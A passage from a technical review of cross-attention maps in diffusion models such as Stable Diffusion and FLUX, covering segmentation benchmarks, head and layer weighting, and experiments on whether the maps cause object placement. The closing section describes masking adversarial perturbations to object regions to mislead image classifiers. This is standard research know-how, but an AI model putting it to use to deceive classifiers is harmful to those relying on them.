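Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on two sets of 100 generated images. The prompts for the first set were captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines for 80 classes of objects. For the second set, they randomly swapped the nouns in such captions to describe scenes that were probably absent from Stable Diffusion's training data. Two annotators then outlined every object they could find in each image that matched a countable noun in its prompt.

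| Method | Realistic prompts, 80 classes | Realistic prompts, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
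| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Mask2Former was trained on COCO's outlines and can label only its 80 classes, so its score drops sharply when other nouns count too. CLIPSeg was also trained on outlines, but it accepts any word, which makes it the fairest comparison for DAAM. It scored about 14 points higher than DAAM on the 80 classes and 11 points higher on all nouns. STEGO was trained without outlines and scored lower than DAAM at τ = 0.4 in every column, though Tang and colleagues point out that DAAM had the advantage of access to the prompt.

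The last row is a baseline in which the mask is the whole image. The overlap there equals the object's share of the picture, which averaged about a fifth. DAAM's 64.8 is far higher. Swapping the nouns lowered DAAM's score by 4 points on the 80 classes at τ = 0.4. CLIPSeg's score also fell by 4 points, so odd scenes don't seem to be a special problem for attention maps.

The test covered only nouns that the annotators had found in the picture. This favored DAAM, because a mask for an object that Stable Diffusion had failed to draw could not lower its score.

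### Ratings for other words

A word like "running" has no definite outline in an image, since it could refer to the runner's legs or the whole runner. Tang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the maps directly. They sampled 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions, giving 2,800 word-prompt pairs, and generated an image and a map for each pair. Each map was scored by three of the fifty raters, who judged how well it reflected its word on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent".

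Raters could also mark a word as too abstract, and one such vote removed the pair. This excluded most articles, conjunctions and prepositions, leaving six parts of speech with enough ratings. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged close to "good" or slightly above it, while numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". At least 90 per cent of the ratings for the first four were "fair" or better, compared with at least 80 per cent for numerals and adverbs.

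These ratings measure whether a map looks plausible, which is a weaker test than comparing it with an outline of the object. The raters saw each map without another word's map beside it for comparison. In a picture of a single runner, any map that highlights the runner will look about right for "running", and Tang and colleagues concede that their map for "quickly" could explain "running" too. The ratings show that the maps of verbs and adjectives aren't random, but not that they are accurate enough to make good masks. The maps of adjectives in particular often spread well beyond the object they describe.

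### Choosing among the heads

DAAM adds up the attention maps from all 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1, including any heads that have little to do with the object. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) use only the heads that respond most to the kind of thing in the picture.

They find these heads with a scoring method from their earlier work. A language model first supplies ten words for each of 34 visual concepts, such as "Animals". While Stable Diffusion generates random images, the program picks one word per concept and computes how each head would divide its attention among the 34 words, using the usual softmax with these words in place of the prompt. It then averages each word's weights over the whole image, and the head earns one point for the concept whose word has the highest average. After many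 images and steps, the program divides each head's points for a concept by that concept's total across all 128 heads. The result is the head's relevance to the concept.

The scores don't depend on where in the image the weights fall. A head that spreads its weight for the animal word evenly over the picture can get as many points as one that marks the animal sharply. So the most relevant heads would not necessarily give the best outlines.

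To test this, Park and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images of each of ten animals, with the prompt "photo of a" followed by the animal's name. They used Grounded-SAM, a text-prompted segmentation system, to produce the reference outlines. The table gives the overlap between the maps and these outlines for different selections of heads.

| τ | 20 most relevant | 30 most relevant | 40 most relevant | All 128 (DAAM) | 30 least relevant |
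|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 46.5 |

The most convincing result is the gap between the 30 most relevant and the 30 least relevant heads, which is 16 points at τ = 0.4 and at least 10 at the other thresholds. The relevance score therefore predicts which heads locate animals well, even though it does not use location.

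The advantage over using all the heads is much smaller, about 2 points at the two lower thresholds and 5 at τ = 0.5. It also depends on using 30 heads, a number Park and colleagues chose on the same 100 images they used for the comparison. At τ = 0.4, both 20 and 40 heads do worse than all 128. If the less relevant heads only added noise, the score should fall steadily as heads are added beyond 30, but it drops from 77.7 to 74.1 and then recovers to 75.4. The peak at 30 may partly reflect these particular images. Repeating the comparison on new images would settle this with little effort.

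Grounded-SAM's mistakes affect every selection of heads, so they distort the scores themselves more than the differences between them, unless some heads happen to share those mistakes. The simple prompts are a bigger limitation. With one animal in the picture, the map only has to separate it from the background, so the test doesn't show whether the selected heads could distinguish a dog from a cat beside it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and one concept.

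In one example with a more complicated picture, Stable Diffusion drew both a rodent and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". The map of "mouse" over all heads marked both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals marked only the rodent, and the 30 most relevant to electronics marked only the computer mouse. If this works in general, choosing heads could be more useful for separating the meanings of a word than for improving outlines.

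These scores are not comparable with those of Tang and colleagues, although both sets include DAAM at τ = 0.4. DAAM scored 64.8 in the earlier test and 75.4 in this one, a difference of more than 10 points, whereas the choice of heads changed its score by about 2. The earlier test used Stable Diffusion 2.0, captions that often mention several objects, and outlines drawn by people. Park and colleagues also don't explain how they scale a map before applying the threshold, so 0.4 may not mean the same thing in both tests. Comparing the 77.7 with CLIPSeg's 78.6 therefore doesn't show that attention maps perform nearly as well as CLIPSeg.

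*Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also weights the heads unequally. At each position, the output of an attention layer is a sum of vectors, one from each head. Meng and colleagues take the dot product of each head's vector with this sum. The larger the result, the more weight they give to that head's map at that position. Unlike the relevance score, this method uses the values as well as the attention weights. On photographs from the Pascal VOC benchmark, the change by itself raised the score of Stable Diffusion XL from 51.1 to 56.1, but that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 44.3 to 44.8. Neither study found a large gain over averaging all the heads for version 1 models.

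### From the first step to the last

The maps also change during generation. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025), a paper on training generators to follow prompts better, shows the maps for "a cat playing chess" at different steps of a Stable Diffusion 2.1 run. In the early steps the layout hasn't settled, and the maps don't locate the cat or the chessboard accurately. In the middle steps they mark the objects precisely. Towards the end the map for "cat" shifts to details such as the face.

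This observation comes from a single prompt, without scores, but it may explain why *AttenCraft* got a worse mask of a cat from a clean latent than from a slightly noisy one. If the map concentrates on the face, a relative threshold can exclude the body, where the values are lower.

A photograph has its layout from the start, and the exact noise level matters little as long as it is low. Meng and colleagues tested four levels between 50 and 200 out of 1,000 on photographs from the Pascal Context benchmark, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 39.7 and 40.4 at all four.

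### Scores on photographs

Photographs are a harder test, and more relevant to anyone who wants to protect or attack an existing picture. The standard collections come with outlines of the objects. *FA-Seg*, a 2025 segmentation method, was tested on 1,449 photographs from Pascal VOC (20 object classes), 5,000 from COCO Object (80 classes) and 5,004 from Pascal Context (59 classes, including background such as trees). A method has to assign every pixel to a class, and its score is averaged over the classes.

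"Pascal VOC" scores can come from two different tests. *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes VOC21, which counts the background as a class, from VOC20, which leaves it out. In a table in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025), CLIP-DINOiser scores 62.1 with the background and 80.9 without it. All the other VOC scores here count the background. That test is also more useful for judging a mask, because a mask has to separate the object from the background.

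*FA-Seg* measures how much self-attention contributes. The method uses a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that needs one step from the photograph towards noise and one step back. It averages the cross-attention maps from the four grid sizes, with a fixed weight for each size. It then multiplies this average by the self-attention weights, as *Dataset Diffusion* does, using each of the four grid sizes in turn, and combines the results. Finally, it repeats the whole process on a mirror image of the photograph and averages the two results.

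| Version of *FA-Seg* | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | COCO Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.0 | 31.3 | 36.2 |
| Without self-attention | 39.6 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| With the true list of classes in each photograph | 69.7 | 45.1 | 38.8 |

Removing self-attention lowers the score on Pascal VOC by 24 points, far more than removing any other component. Leaving out the mirror image, for instance, lowers it by 0.4 points. Cross-attention locates the object, but this method, at least, also requires self-attention to fill in the shape.

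*FA-Seg* also compares the grid sizes, with self-attention switched on throughout:

| Cross-attention maps used | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|
| 8 × 8 only | 55.9 |
| 16 × 16 only | 61.2 |
| 32 × 32 only | 40.0 |
| 64 × 64 only | 15.2 |
| All four, equal weights | 62.0 |
| All four, with 70 per cent of the weight on 16 × 16 and none on 64 × 64 | 64.0 |

The finest grid is almost useless alone, although its cells are only 8 pixels wide. Voynov and colleagues found that the finer layers respond more to appearance than to objects. But averaging all four sizes gives a slightly better result than 16 × 16 alone, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that every layer size helped. The last row slightly overstates the method's performance, since *FA-Seg* chose its weights partly based on these results.

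Maps refined with self-attention need a higher cut-off (τ) than DAAM's. On Pascal VOC, *FA-Seg* scores 59.9 with a cut-off of 0.4, 64.0 with 0.55 and 58.6 with 0.65. A τ of 0.4 carried over from plain cross-attention maps may therefore be too low for refined ones.

### Knowing what is in the picture

The third row of the first *FA-Seg* table, which uses the true list of classes, is the most relevant to someone with a single photograph, because they know what is in it and can supply the list themselves. The words they choose must also suit the model. *FA-Seg* normally uses two other models to predict which classes a photograph contains. Replacing those predictions with the correct list adds 6 points on Pascal VOC and 14 on Pascal Context.

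Once a caption contains the right words, the rest of it makes little difference. On Pascal VOC, *FA-Seg* scored 63.6 with the plain caption "A photo of" plus the class names, and between 63.4 and 64.0 with captions from four captioning models.

Naming objects that are not in the image does more damage. When *FA-Seg* included classes that were absent from a photograph, their maps still highlighted parts of the image. Methods that compare several words usually rescale each word's map to run from 0 to 1, which puts absent objects on the same scale as present ones. Meng and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o list the objects in each photograph beforehand, though they consider relying on another model a drawback.

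Raw attention weights can differ a lot in scale between words in the same prompt. For "a cat eating a sandwich", *D-Fusion* uses hand-picked cut-offs of 0.03 for the cat and 0.005 for the sandwich. Meng and colleagues show a picture in which the lowest weight of "cat" is almost as high as the highest weight of "grass".

### Removing the start token's influence

Stretching a whole map cannot correct every distortion, because it keeps the values in the same order. Meng and colleagues found that the start token tends to receive more of the weight in the background than on the main object. Suppose a position on the cat gives 0.60 to the start token, 0.30 to "cat" and 0.10 to "grass", while a position on the grass gives them 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06 respectively. The map for "grass" is then brighter on the cat than on the grass, both before and after stretching.

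Their remedy is to drop the start token and the words without content, and to divide each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights at that position:

new weight of word j at position i = Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ Aᵢₖ

where A is the averaged attention map and the sum runs only over the words for objects. On the cat, "grass" now gets 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. On the grass it gets 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, so the map points to the right place. The calculation needs at least two objects in the prompt, since a single word would get a weight of 1 everywhere. Someone who wants a mask for a lone cat would have to name the background as well.

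The complete method combines this rescaling with the head weights described above and automatic layer weights. A layer gets more weight if its self-attention map resembles one computed from the model's internal features. The method then multiplies the result by self-attention, as earlier methods do. On Pascal VOC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 44.3 with a plain average over layers, 52.6 with the rescaling alone and 60.7 with the complete method. For Stable Diffusion XL, the rescaling alone added only 0.3 points and the layer weights 0.2, but the complete method raised the score from 51.1 to 65.6. The parts evidently depend on each other, so using only one of them may help very little.

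### Beside dedicated segmentation methods

Most methods for segmenting photographs by arbitrary words build on CLIP rather than an image generator. The table compares some of them with the attention maps. None of the methods in the table were trained on hand-drawn outlines of the test classes.

| Method | Starts from | Pascal VOC | COCO Object | Scores reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over layers | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.3 | 32.3 | Meng and colleagues |
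| Hand-picked layers | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51.1 | 36.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| Automatic weights and rescaling | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 60.7 | 39.2 | Meng and colleagues |
| Automatic weights and rescaling | Stable Diffusion XL | 65.6 | 44.3 | Meng and colleagues |
| Automatic weights and rescaling | FLUX | 70.7 | 48.1 | Meng and colleagues |
| *FA-Seg* | Fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64.0 | 36.2 | *FA-Seg* |
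| SCLIP | CLIP | 59.1 | 30.5 | *FA-Seg* |
| SAM-CLIP | CLIP and a segmentation model | 60.6 | 31.5 | *FA-Seg* |
| CLIP-DINOiser | CLIP and DINO, an image network | 62.1 | 34.8 | *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* |

Refined attention maps score at least as well as these CLIP methods, and those from FLUX score clearly higher. The plain average over layers scores much lower on Pascal VOC. But differences of a few points between rows from different papers mean little, because the papers set up their tests differently. For example, *FA-Seg* lists a Pascal VOC score of 29.3 for MaskCLIP, an older method, while Meng and colleagues list 38.8. The object lists from GPT-4o may also have helped the FLUX result, although Meng and colleagues report that an earlier attention method did worse with those lists than with its own.

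*FA-Seg* acknowledges that models trained on dense hand-drawn outlines typically score higher than methods without such training. In Tang and colleagues' test on generated images, such models scored 14 to 19 points higher than DAAM on the 80 classes. Someone who only needs an accurate mask of a common object in a photograph would probably do better with one of these models. Attention maps make more sense when the generator has to run anyway.

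Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *FA-Seg* takes 0.36 seconds per photograph on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to guess the classes. InvSeg, which adjusts the numbers representing the prompt for each photograph, takes 7.9 seconds on a data-centre card and scores 63.4 on Pascal VOC, slightly less than *FA-Seg*.

Some consistent failures don't show up in the averages. *FA-Seg* has trouble with overlapping objects, adjacent classes that look alike, and small objects. Meng and colleagues show a busy scene in which every model they tried, including FLUX, missed a small person. They suggest that the autoencoder's compression loses such objects or that small objects are rare in the training data. In Stable Diffusion 1, the coarse grids probably also contribute. A face 64 pixels wide covers only about two cells by two on the 16 × 16 grid, which otherwise gives the best maps.

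## Do the maps decide where things appear, or only reflect it?

A map can outline a cat perfectly without having helped to put it there. The layer computes its queries from the half-finished picture, so once a cat has begun to form, the map for "cat" will be bright on it, whatever made it form in that spot. Overlap scores can't tell these cases apart. People who use the maps often run together three claims that need different evidence:

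- The map matches the object's place. Comparing maps with outlines is enough to show this, and for large, single objects the match is fairly good.
- Changing the map moves or reshapes the object. This takes an experiment in which someone overwrites the map, keeps the starting noise the same and looks at what happens to the picture.
- The map accounts for everything the word did to the picture. To show this, one would have to delete the word's contribution wherever its map is dark and find that the picture stays the same.

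Experiments support the claim about moving objects, with some reservations, but most of the evidence is against the idea that a word's map accounts for all its effects.

### Keeping the maps and changing the words

Changing one word of a prompt usually produces a very different picture, even from the same starting noise. Prompt-to-Prompt, a method by Hertz and colleagues, avoids this by running the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At every step, it replaces the new run's cross-attention maps with those from the old run. The values still come from the new prompt.

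When they changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in this way, the cake kept its shape and the background stayed the same, except that the lemons in it turned into pumpkins. Without the copied maps, the same noise produced a picture with a completely new structure. In another example, they copied only the map for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly stayed the same while its surroundings changed.

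Overwriting the maps changes the picture, so they do more than reflect it. Copied maps can even have too strong an effect. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in a prompt and copied the original maps at every step, the model still produced a bicycle. They therefore copy the maps only during the early steps, when the composition takes shape, and use the new word's own maps after that.

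These results are example pictures from Imagen, with no count of how often the method works. They show that the maps can hold objects in place, but not that the maps can move them. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't move an existing object across the picture.

Prompt-to-Prompt can also multiply one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, for instance to put more or less snow on a mountain. This scaling provides little evidence about location, because in the attention formula, doubling a token's weights everywhere has the same effect on the layer's output as doubling its value vector. The word contributes more, but in the same proportions across the picture.

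### Confining a phrase to a box

He and colleagues tested movement more directly. Their program adds the name of each object to the caption and multiplies that name's weights by a mask that is 1 inside a chosen box and 0 outside. They took 1,095 layouts from COCO, each with two to four objects, and ran an object detector on the generated pictures. The table's last column, mAP50, summarises how precisely the detector's boxes match the requested ones, counting a box as correct if the overlap exceeds 50 per cent.

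| Method | Precision | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.059 |
| The same, with phrases confined to boxes | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| GLIGEN | 0.738 | 0.628 | 0.674 |
| GLIGEN, with phrases confined to boxes | 0.797 | 0.700 | 0.781 |
| Real photographs | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.638 |

The unmodified model receives no information about the boxes, so its score of 0.059 reflects chance. Confining the phrases' attention to their boxes nearly tripled the score, which is good evidence that moving the attention tends to move the object. But the higher score is still far below that of GLIGEN, a version of Stable Diffusion with extra layers trained to follow boxes. Controlling the cross-attention of an ordinary model evidently wasn't enough for most objects.

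Two details of the set-up make the size of the effect hard to interpret. He and colleagues multiplied the weights of the added phrases by 10, so part of the gain could come from the extra weight rather than the phrases' location. But they left the caption unmasked, so if it already mentions a dog, that word can still influence the whole picture, which may have lowered the score.

The method did better when it only had to separate two things. For prompts such as "a blue backpack and a red chair", He and colleagues confined the first object to the left half and the second to the right. Human raters found both objects in the right colours in 81 per cent of the pictures, up from 45 per cent. The share with a missing or wrong object fell from 28 to 7 per cent. Objects could still go missing. In one COCO example, a woman mentioned in the caption was absent with and without the control.

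Self-attention also affects the layout. He and colleagues combined their method with MultiDiffusion, which denoises each region with its own prompt and merges the results. They treat MultiDiffusion as a way of controlling self-attention. The combination reached an mAP50 of 0.293, compared with 0.257 for MultiDiffusion alone. Using MultiDiffusion for more of the denoising steps made the pictures match the boxes better but look less realistic.

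### Steering the latent instead of the map

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of making an object appear inside a given box. One forces the maps of the chosen words into the desired pattern, similar to the method of He and colleagues. The other measures how far the maps are from that pattern, computes how the error depends on the latent, and adjusts the latent to reduce it, without directly changing the attention weights. The second method is slower, but Chen and colleagues found it more refined, because changing the latent also shifts the maps of words that nobody targeted. Forcing one word's map leaves the others unchanged, even though those maps may carry some of the same information.

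Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues, adjusts the latent to rescue subjects that Stable Diffusion would leave out. At each step the program averages the 16 × 16 maps, removes the start token, and applies softmax again to the remaining tokens. It then smooths the map of each subject and computes

L = max over subjects s of (1 − max Aₛ)

where max Aₛ is the highest value in the map of subject s. If "cat" peaks at 0.7 and "frog" at 0.1, their errors are 0.3 and 0.9, so L is 0.9 and the program works on the frog. It changes the latent z to

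z′ = z − α · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the latent and α sets the size of the change. At three points in the first half of the run, the program repeats the update until every subject's peak reaches a minimum, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. It makes no changes in the last 25 of the 50 steps, because by then objects no longer change places.

In the published examples, subjects that Stable Diffusion had left out then appeared. The maps are smoothed because a single bright cell can come from a patch that merely resembles part of the subject, such as a silhouette like an animal's body part. Chefer and colleagues still report failures of this kind with smoothing. Too many updates can also push the latent so far from the training data that the picture becomes incoherent.

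Changing the latent gives weaker evidence about cause than overwriting a map, because it also alters the queries, the self-attention and everything else the U-Net computes. The program uses the map to compute which way to change the latent, but the frog could then appear through any of these routes.

Chefer and colleagues also looked at the maps for the pictures that needed correcting. When the model had drawn a cat but no frog, the map for "cat" highlighted the cat, but the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. So a bright area in a word's map does not guarantee that the word produced anything there.

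### Where a token contributes, and what it contributes

The maps also leave out the values, which determine what a token adds to the picture. Take the position from the first section where "start", "cat" and "mat" had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real values are lists of numbers, but suppose that each token had just one:

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
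| cat | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| mat | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

The token with the smallest weight makes the largest contribution. The attention maps would give the opposite impression, with "start" brightest and "mat" darkest.

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied the values in detail. They write the change that a cross-attention layer makes to the image features as

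Δz = A · c · W

where A is the table of attention weights and c contains the encoded tokens. W combines two learned matrices, one that turns tokens into values and one that turns the result into image features. They call the calculation of A the query-key circuit and the multiplication by W the output-value circuit. A changes at every step as the picture develops, while W stays fixed after training.

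Singular value decomposition splits each head's W into components. Each component responds to one direction in the text encoding and adds one pattern to the image features. To find the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues encode two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and rank the components of all heads by how much their response differs between the two. They can then delete or strengthen the highest-ranked components.

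In Stable Diffusion 2.1, deleting the top 15 to 20 per cent of components removed the concept from the picture, but deleting more than 30 per cent could spoil the whole picture. When Bae and colleagues kept only the components for neon light, the model drew glowing outlines where neon signs would normally be. By contrast, keeping only the components for nudity produced complete human figures.

They also tested the deletion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts that other researchers had designed to elicit nudity. Deleting the top 20 per cent of the components reduced the share of prompts that produced detectable nudity from 25 to 4 per cent on one benchmark, from 70 to 19 per cent on another, and from 98 to 41 per cent on the hardest. An existing filter, SLD-Strong, did better on all three. The result still matters for understanding the maps, because the deletion changed what the model drew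 by altering only W, which has no part in calculating the weights within a layer.

The two circuits are separate only within one layer. Changing a value alters the image features, and the next layer computes its queries from those features, so its map changes too. Bae and colleagues did not prevent this, so their experiments don't show how much of an effect would remain if the maps were held fixed.

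### Adjectives that spread

Tang and colleagues generated a picture from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed the adjective while keeping all the cross-attention maps from the original prompt. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it became wooden. In "a bumpy ball rolling down a hill", changing "bumpy" to "smooth" made the ground flatter, and changing it to "spiky" added blades of grass. Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street.

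Visibly different pictures can therefore have the same maps, and an adjective can affect much more than the noun it describes. But the map for "rusty" was spread widely over the picture, so the shed may have changed because the layer drew on the adjective there. This means the example doesn't quite prove that words act where their own maps are dark. Tang and colleagues also show only a few examples, although for colours they suggest measuring the tint of the background.

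An adjective's map typically spreads beyond the noun it describes. Tang and colleagues compared thresholded maps for pairs of grammatically related words in 1,000 COCO captions. On average, 78 per cent of a noun's mask lay inside its adjective's mask, but only 62 per cent of the adjective's mask lay inside the noun's. Verbs also had larger masks than their objects. A mask is rarely exclusive to one word, and even pairs of unrelated words from the same caption overlapped by 47.5 per cent, measured as intersection over union.

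Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried to stop attributes from spreading to the wrong objects. For the prompt "a golden ingot and fish", for example, a model may draw a golden ingot and a goldfish. Their method generates the picture once to find each noun's map, then generates it again, blocking each adjective wherever its noun's rescaled map is below a threshold. Unlike the mask of He and colleagues, which comes after softmax and does not redistribute the removed weight, this block comes before softmax, so the other tokens take over the adjective's weight. In the paper's examples, attributes spread less to the wrong objects, which suggests that the adjective's weights outside its noun had affected the picture.

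Their first run can stop after a tenth of the steps, and attributes still match objects almost as well. The early maps are evidently good enough to separate the nouns, although their outlines may still be rough.

### A giraffe and a zebra

The maps of similar nouns overlap for a different reason. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" and "a cake and a bus". Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of the pictures when the nouns belonged to the same category, and in 61 per cent when they didn't. On average, the two nouns' maps overlapped by 46.7 per cent when the nouns were similar and 22.9 per cent when they weren't.

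Pictures were much less likely to contain both objects when the two nouns' maps overlapped heavily. Both objects appeared in roughly three quarters of the pictures where the overlap was 40 per cent or less, but in only 10 to 36 per cent of those where it was 60 per cent or more, depending on whether the nouns were similar.

The overlap may make the model merge the animals, or it may be a result of the merging. If the model has drawn only a giraffe, the brightest part of the map for "zebra" may well be on the giraffe, since nothing else in the picture resembles a zebra. Incorrect pictures had more overlap even when the nouns were dissimilar, which fits both explanations. Either way, a mask for "zebra" made from such a picture would mark the giraffe.

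### Keeping the layout through self-attention

Liu and colleagues came to doubt Prompt-to-Prompt when they edited pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tried to change a dog into a rabbit and a black car into a coral one, varying the layers in which they copied the changed word's map from the original image. Copying it in all the layers gave the worst results, with the dog only partly becoming a rabbit and the car not turning coral. Both edits worked with no copying. In other examples, white cars stayed white, and sheep edited into giraffes, leopards and tigers still looked partly like sheep.

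Their explanation is that the map contains features of the word as well as its location. The classifier that recognised animals from their maps could also identify a colour from the map of the colour word, with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy averaged over layers. This shows that the map contains colour information, but not that the U-Net uses it as colour. The layer can use the weights only to mix values, and the values came from the new prompt, so the old weights may instead have given "coral" too little influence where the paint should have changed. Both explanations are consistent with the result from Hertz and colleagues, in which reusing the old maps with a prompt for a car still produced a bicycle.

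Liu and colleagues then copied the self-attention maps instead and let the new prompt determine the cross-attention maps. Copying the self-attention maps in all 16 layers preserved so much of the old picture's structure that the edit failed. Copying only layers 4 to 14 kept most of the structure and let the edit succeed. They compared this method with Prompt-to-Prompt using a score that measures whether the picture changes in the same direction as the text. On photographs of cars, their method scored 0.261 and Prompt-to-Prompt 0.229. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the scores were closer, at 0.247 and 0.243.

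One can therefore preserve a layout without copying any cross-attention map. Cross-attention may still help create the layout. If the old picture was generated from a prompt, the words had already influenced the image during the run that produced its self-attention maps. But once the picture has a structure, self-attention can preserve it, so a word's cross-attention map only partly explains why the object has its shape.

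### Information under another token's name

Information about a word is sometimes in another word's token, because the text encoder mixes words. In "a red car", for example, "car" may also convey the colour. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving their classifier the map of a different word from the same prompt. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over layers, for five of the ten colours.

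| Colour in the prompt | From the map for "a" | From the map for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0% | 26% |
| white | 28% | 54% |
| orange | 0% | 80% |
| yellow | 2% | 16% |
| red | 19% | 38% |

The accuracies for "a" average about 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten colours. Those for "car" average 43 per cent, so its map contains traces of the colour. Blocking "red" at some position would not necessarily remove the red there, because the layer might still get it from "car". Trusca and colleagues therefore also change the text encoding. They encode each phrase of the prompt separately, so that "golden" is less likely to leak into "fish".

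The start and padding tokens receive much of the attention weight, and their maps follow the image's layout. *LoCo* (2023), a method for placing objects in boxes, steers the maps of the prompt's words, but objects can still spill out when boxes are close together. It therefore also uses the maps of the start and padding tokens to keep the objects inside.

However, a token's map can follow the layout even if the token doesn't affect the picture. *Padding Tone* describes a test that replaces either the padding or the words with blank padding tokens. If the padding carries the meaning of the prompt, replacing it should change the picture, and the picture should still show some of the prompt when the words are replaced.

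*Padding Tone* found that padding tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX carry meaningful information during denoising, even when the text encoder has put none there. Joint attention updates the text tokens along with the image, so the model can use the padding as extra storage. A mask made only from the column for "cat" would leave out any information the model carries in the padding.

### Newer tests

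*Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses early attention maps from FLUX to predict how good the finished picture will be. An object's map soon settles into a compact area if the model goes on to draw the object properly, but spreads over irrelevant regions or keeps shifting if the model fails to. This can help users abandon bad pictures early, but it doesn't show whether the map causes the failure or only reflects it, since the prediction could succeed either way.

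*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) adds a word to the prompt partway through a run of Stable Diffusion XL. The word's map tends to be clearer and more focused when the word is added at a point where such additions usually succeed than at a point where they usually fail. Because the experiment changes the prompt and observes the map, it shows that the map responds to the word's success, but not that the map causes it. The comparison also relies on inspecting example maps.

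The deletions by Bae and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they remove part of cross-attention's output and then check the image. But they remove it everywhere in the image. A decisive test would compare two runs from the same starting noise, one deleting the contribution of "cat" only outside its mask and the other only inside it.

### What this means for a mask

A mask made from a word's cross-attention map marks the positions that draw most on that word, so it can miss things that are in the picture only because of the word. A cat's shadow on a mat is a likely example. The positions in the shadow may match "mat" better than "cat", so "cat" gets little weight there. The mask can also miss the changes an adjective makes to the rest of a scene, or a tail that the model completes mainly through self-attention. Lowering the threshold may recover some of these areas, but their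 weight can be so low that the mask would also include most of the background.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the mask. The model did not decide where a cat appears in a photograph, so if the mask only has to keep noise on the visible cat, the map just needs to match the cat's outline. A matching outline is not enough if the noise is meant to disrupt everything a generator does with the word "cat". If the noise is confined to the mask, the generator may still get the missing information from the surroundings, self-attention and the other tokens. Noise that changes the attention weights may also leave the values intact, which is a reason to target the layer's output instead.

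## What happens when an attack on an image classifier is confined to the marked region?

Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph of a cat has to change the picture without making the change obvious. Changing only the cat may help, because small changes show up more on a plain wall than in fur. Two groups have tried this, using masks to confine the changes made by attacks that run Stable Diffusion. In both studies, the masks brought the pictures closer to ordinary photographs by automatic measures. In one study the masked attack lost a third or more of its effect on other classifiers, while in the other the mask barely weakened the attack. The choice of classifiers tested explains most of this difference.

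### Putting the original background back

Write x for the photograph and x′ for the version that the attack has altered. The mask M combines them:

x′·M + x·(1 − M)

Where M is 1, the pixel comes from the altered picture, and where M is 0, it comes from the photograph. A soft mask blends the two, so a pixel with a value of 100 in the photograph and 130 in the altered picture becomes 109 where M is 0.3. The formula simplifies to x + (x′ − x)·M, which is the photograph plus the masked change. *DDAP* (2024), a method for protecting photographs, uses this form to place its noise.

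Zhao, Liang and colleagues, who presented the *ObjectAdv* attack at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that objects are a good place to hide changes because they generally contain edges and complex texture. They add that changes there should also be effective because the object matters a great deal to the classifier's decision. The texture argument depends on the photograph, though, and would fail for a white plate on a patterned tablecloth.

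An attack that regenerates the whole photograph slightly changes the background, because the autoencoder loses detail and DDIM inversion is inexact. These changes are unnecessary for the attack, and compositing with a hard mask also removes them by restoring the original background pixels.

Both studies apply the mask while computing the change, because computing a change for the whole picture and then cutting away the background part might remove the part that fooled the classifier. The program runs the classifier on the combined picture and searches for a change inside the mask that fools the classifier.

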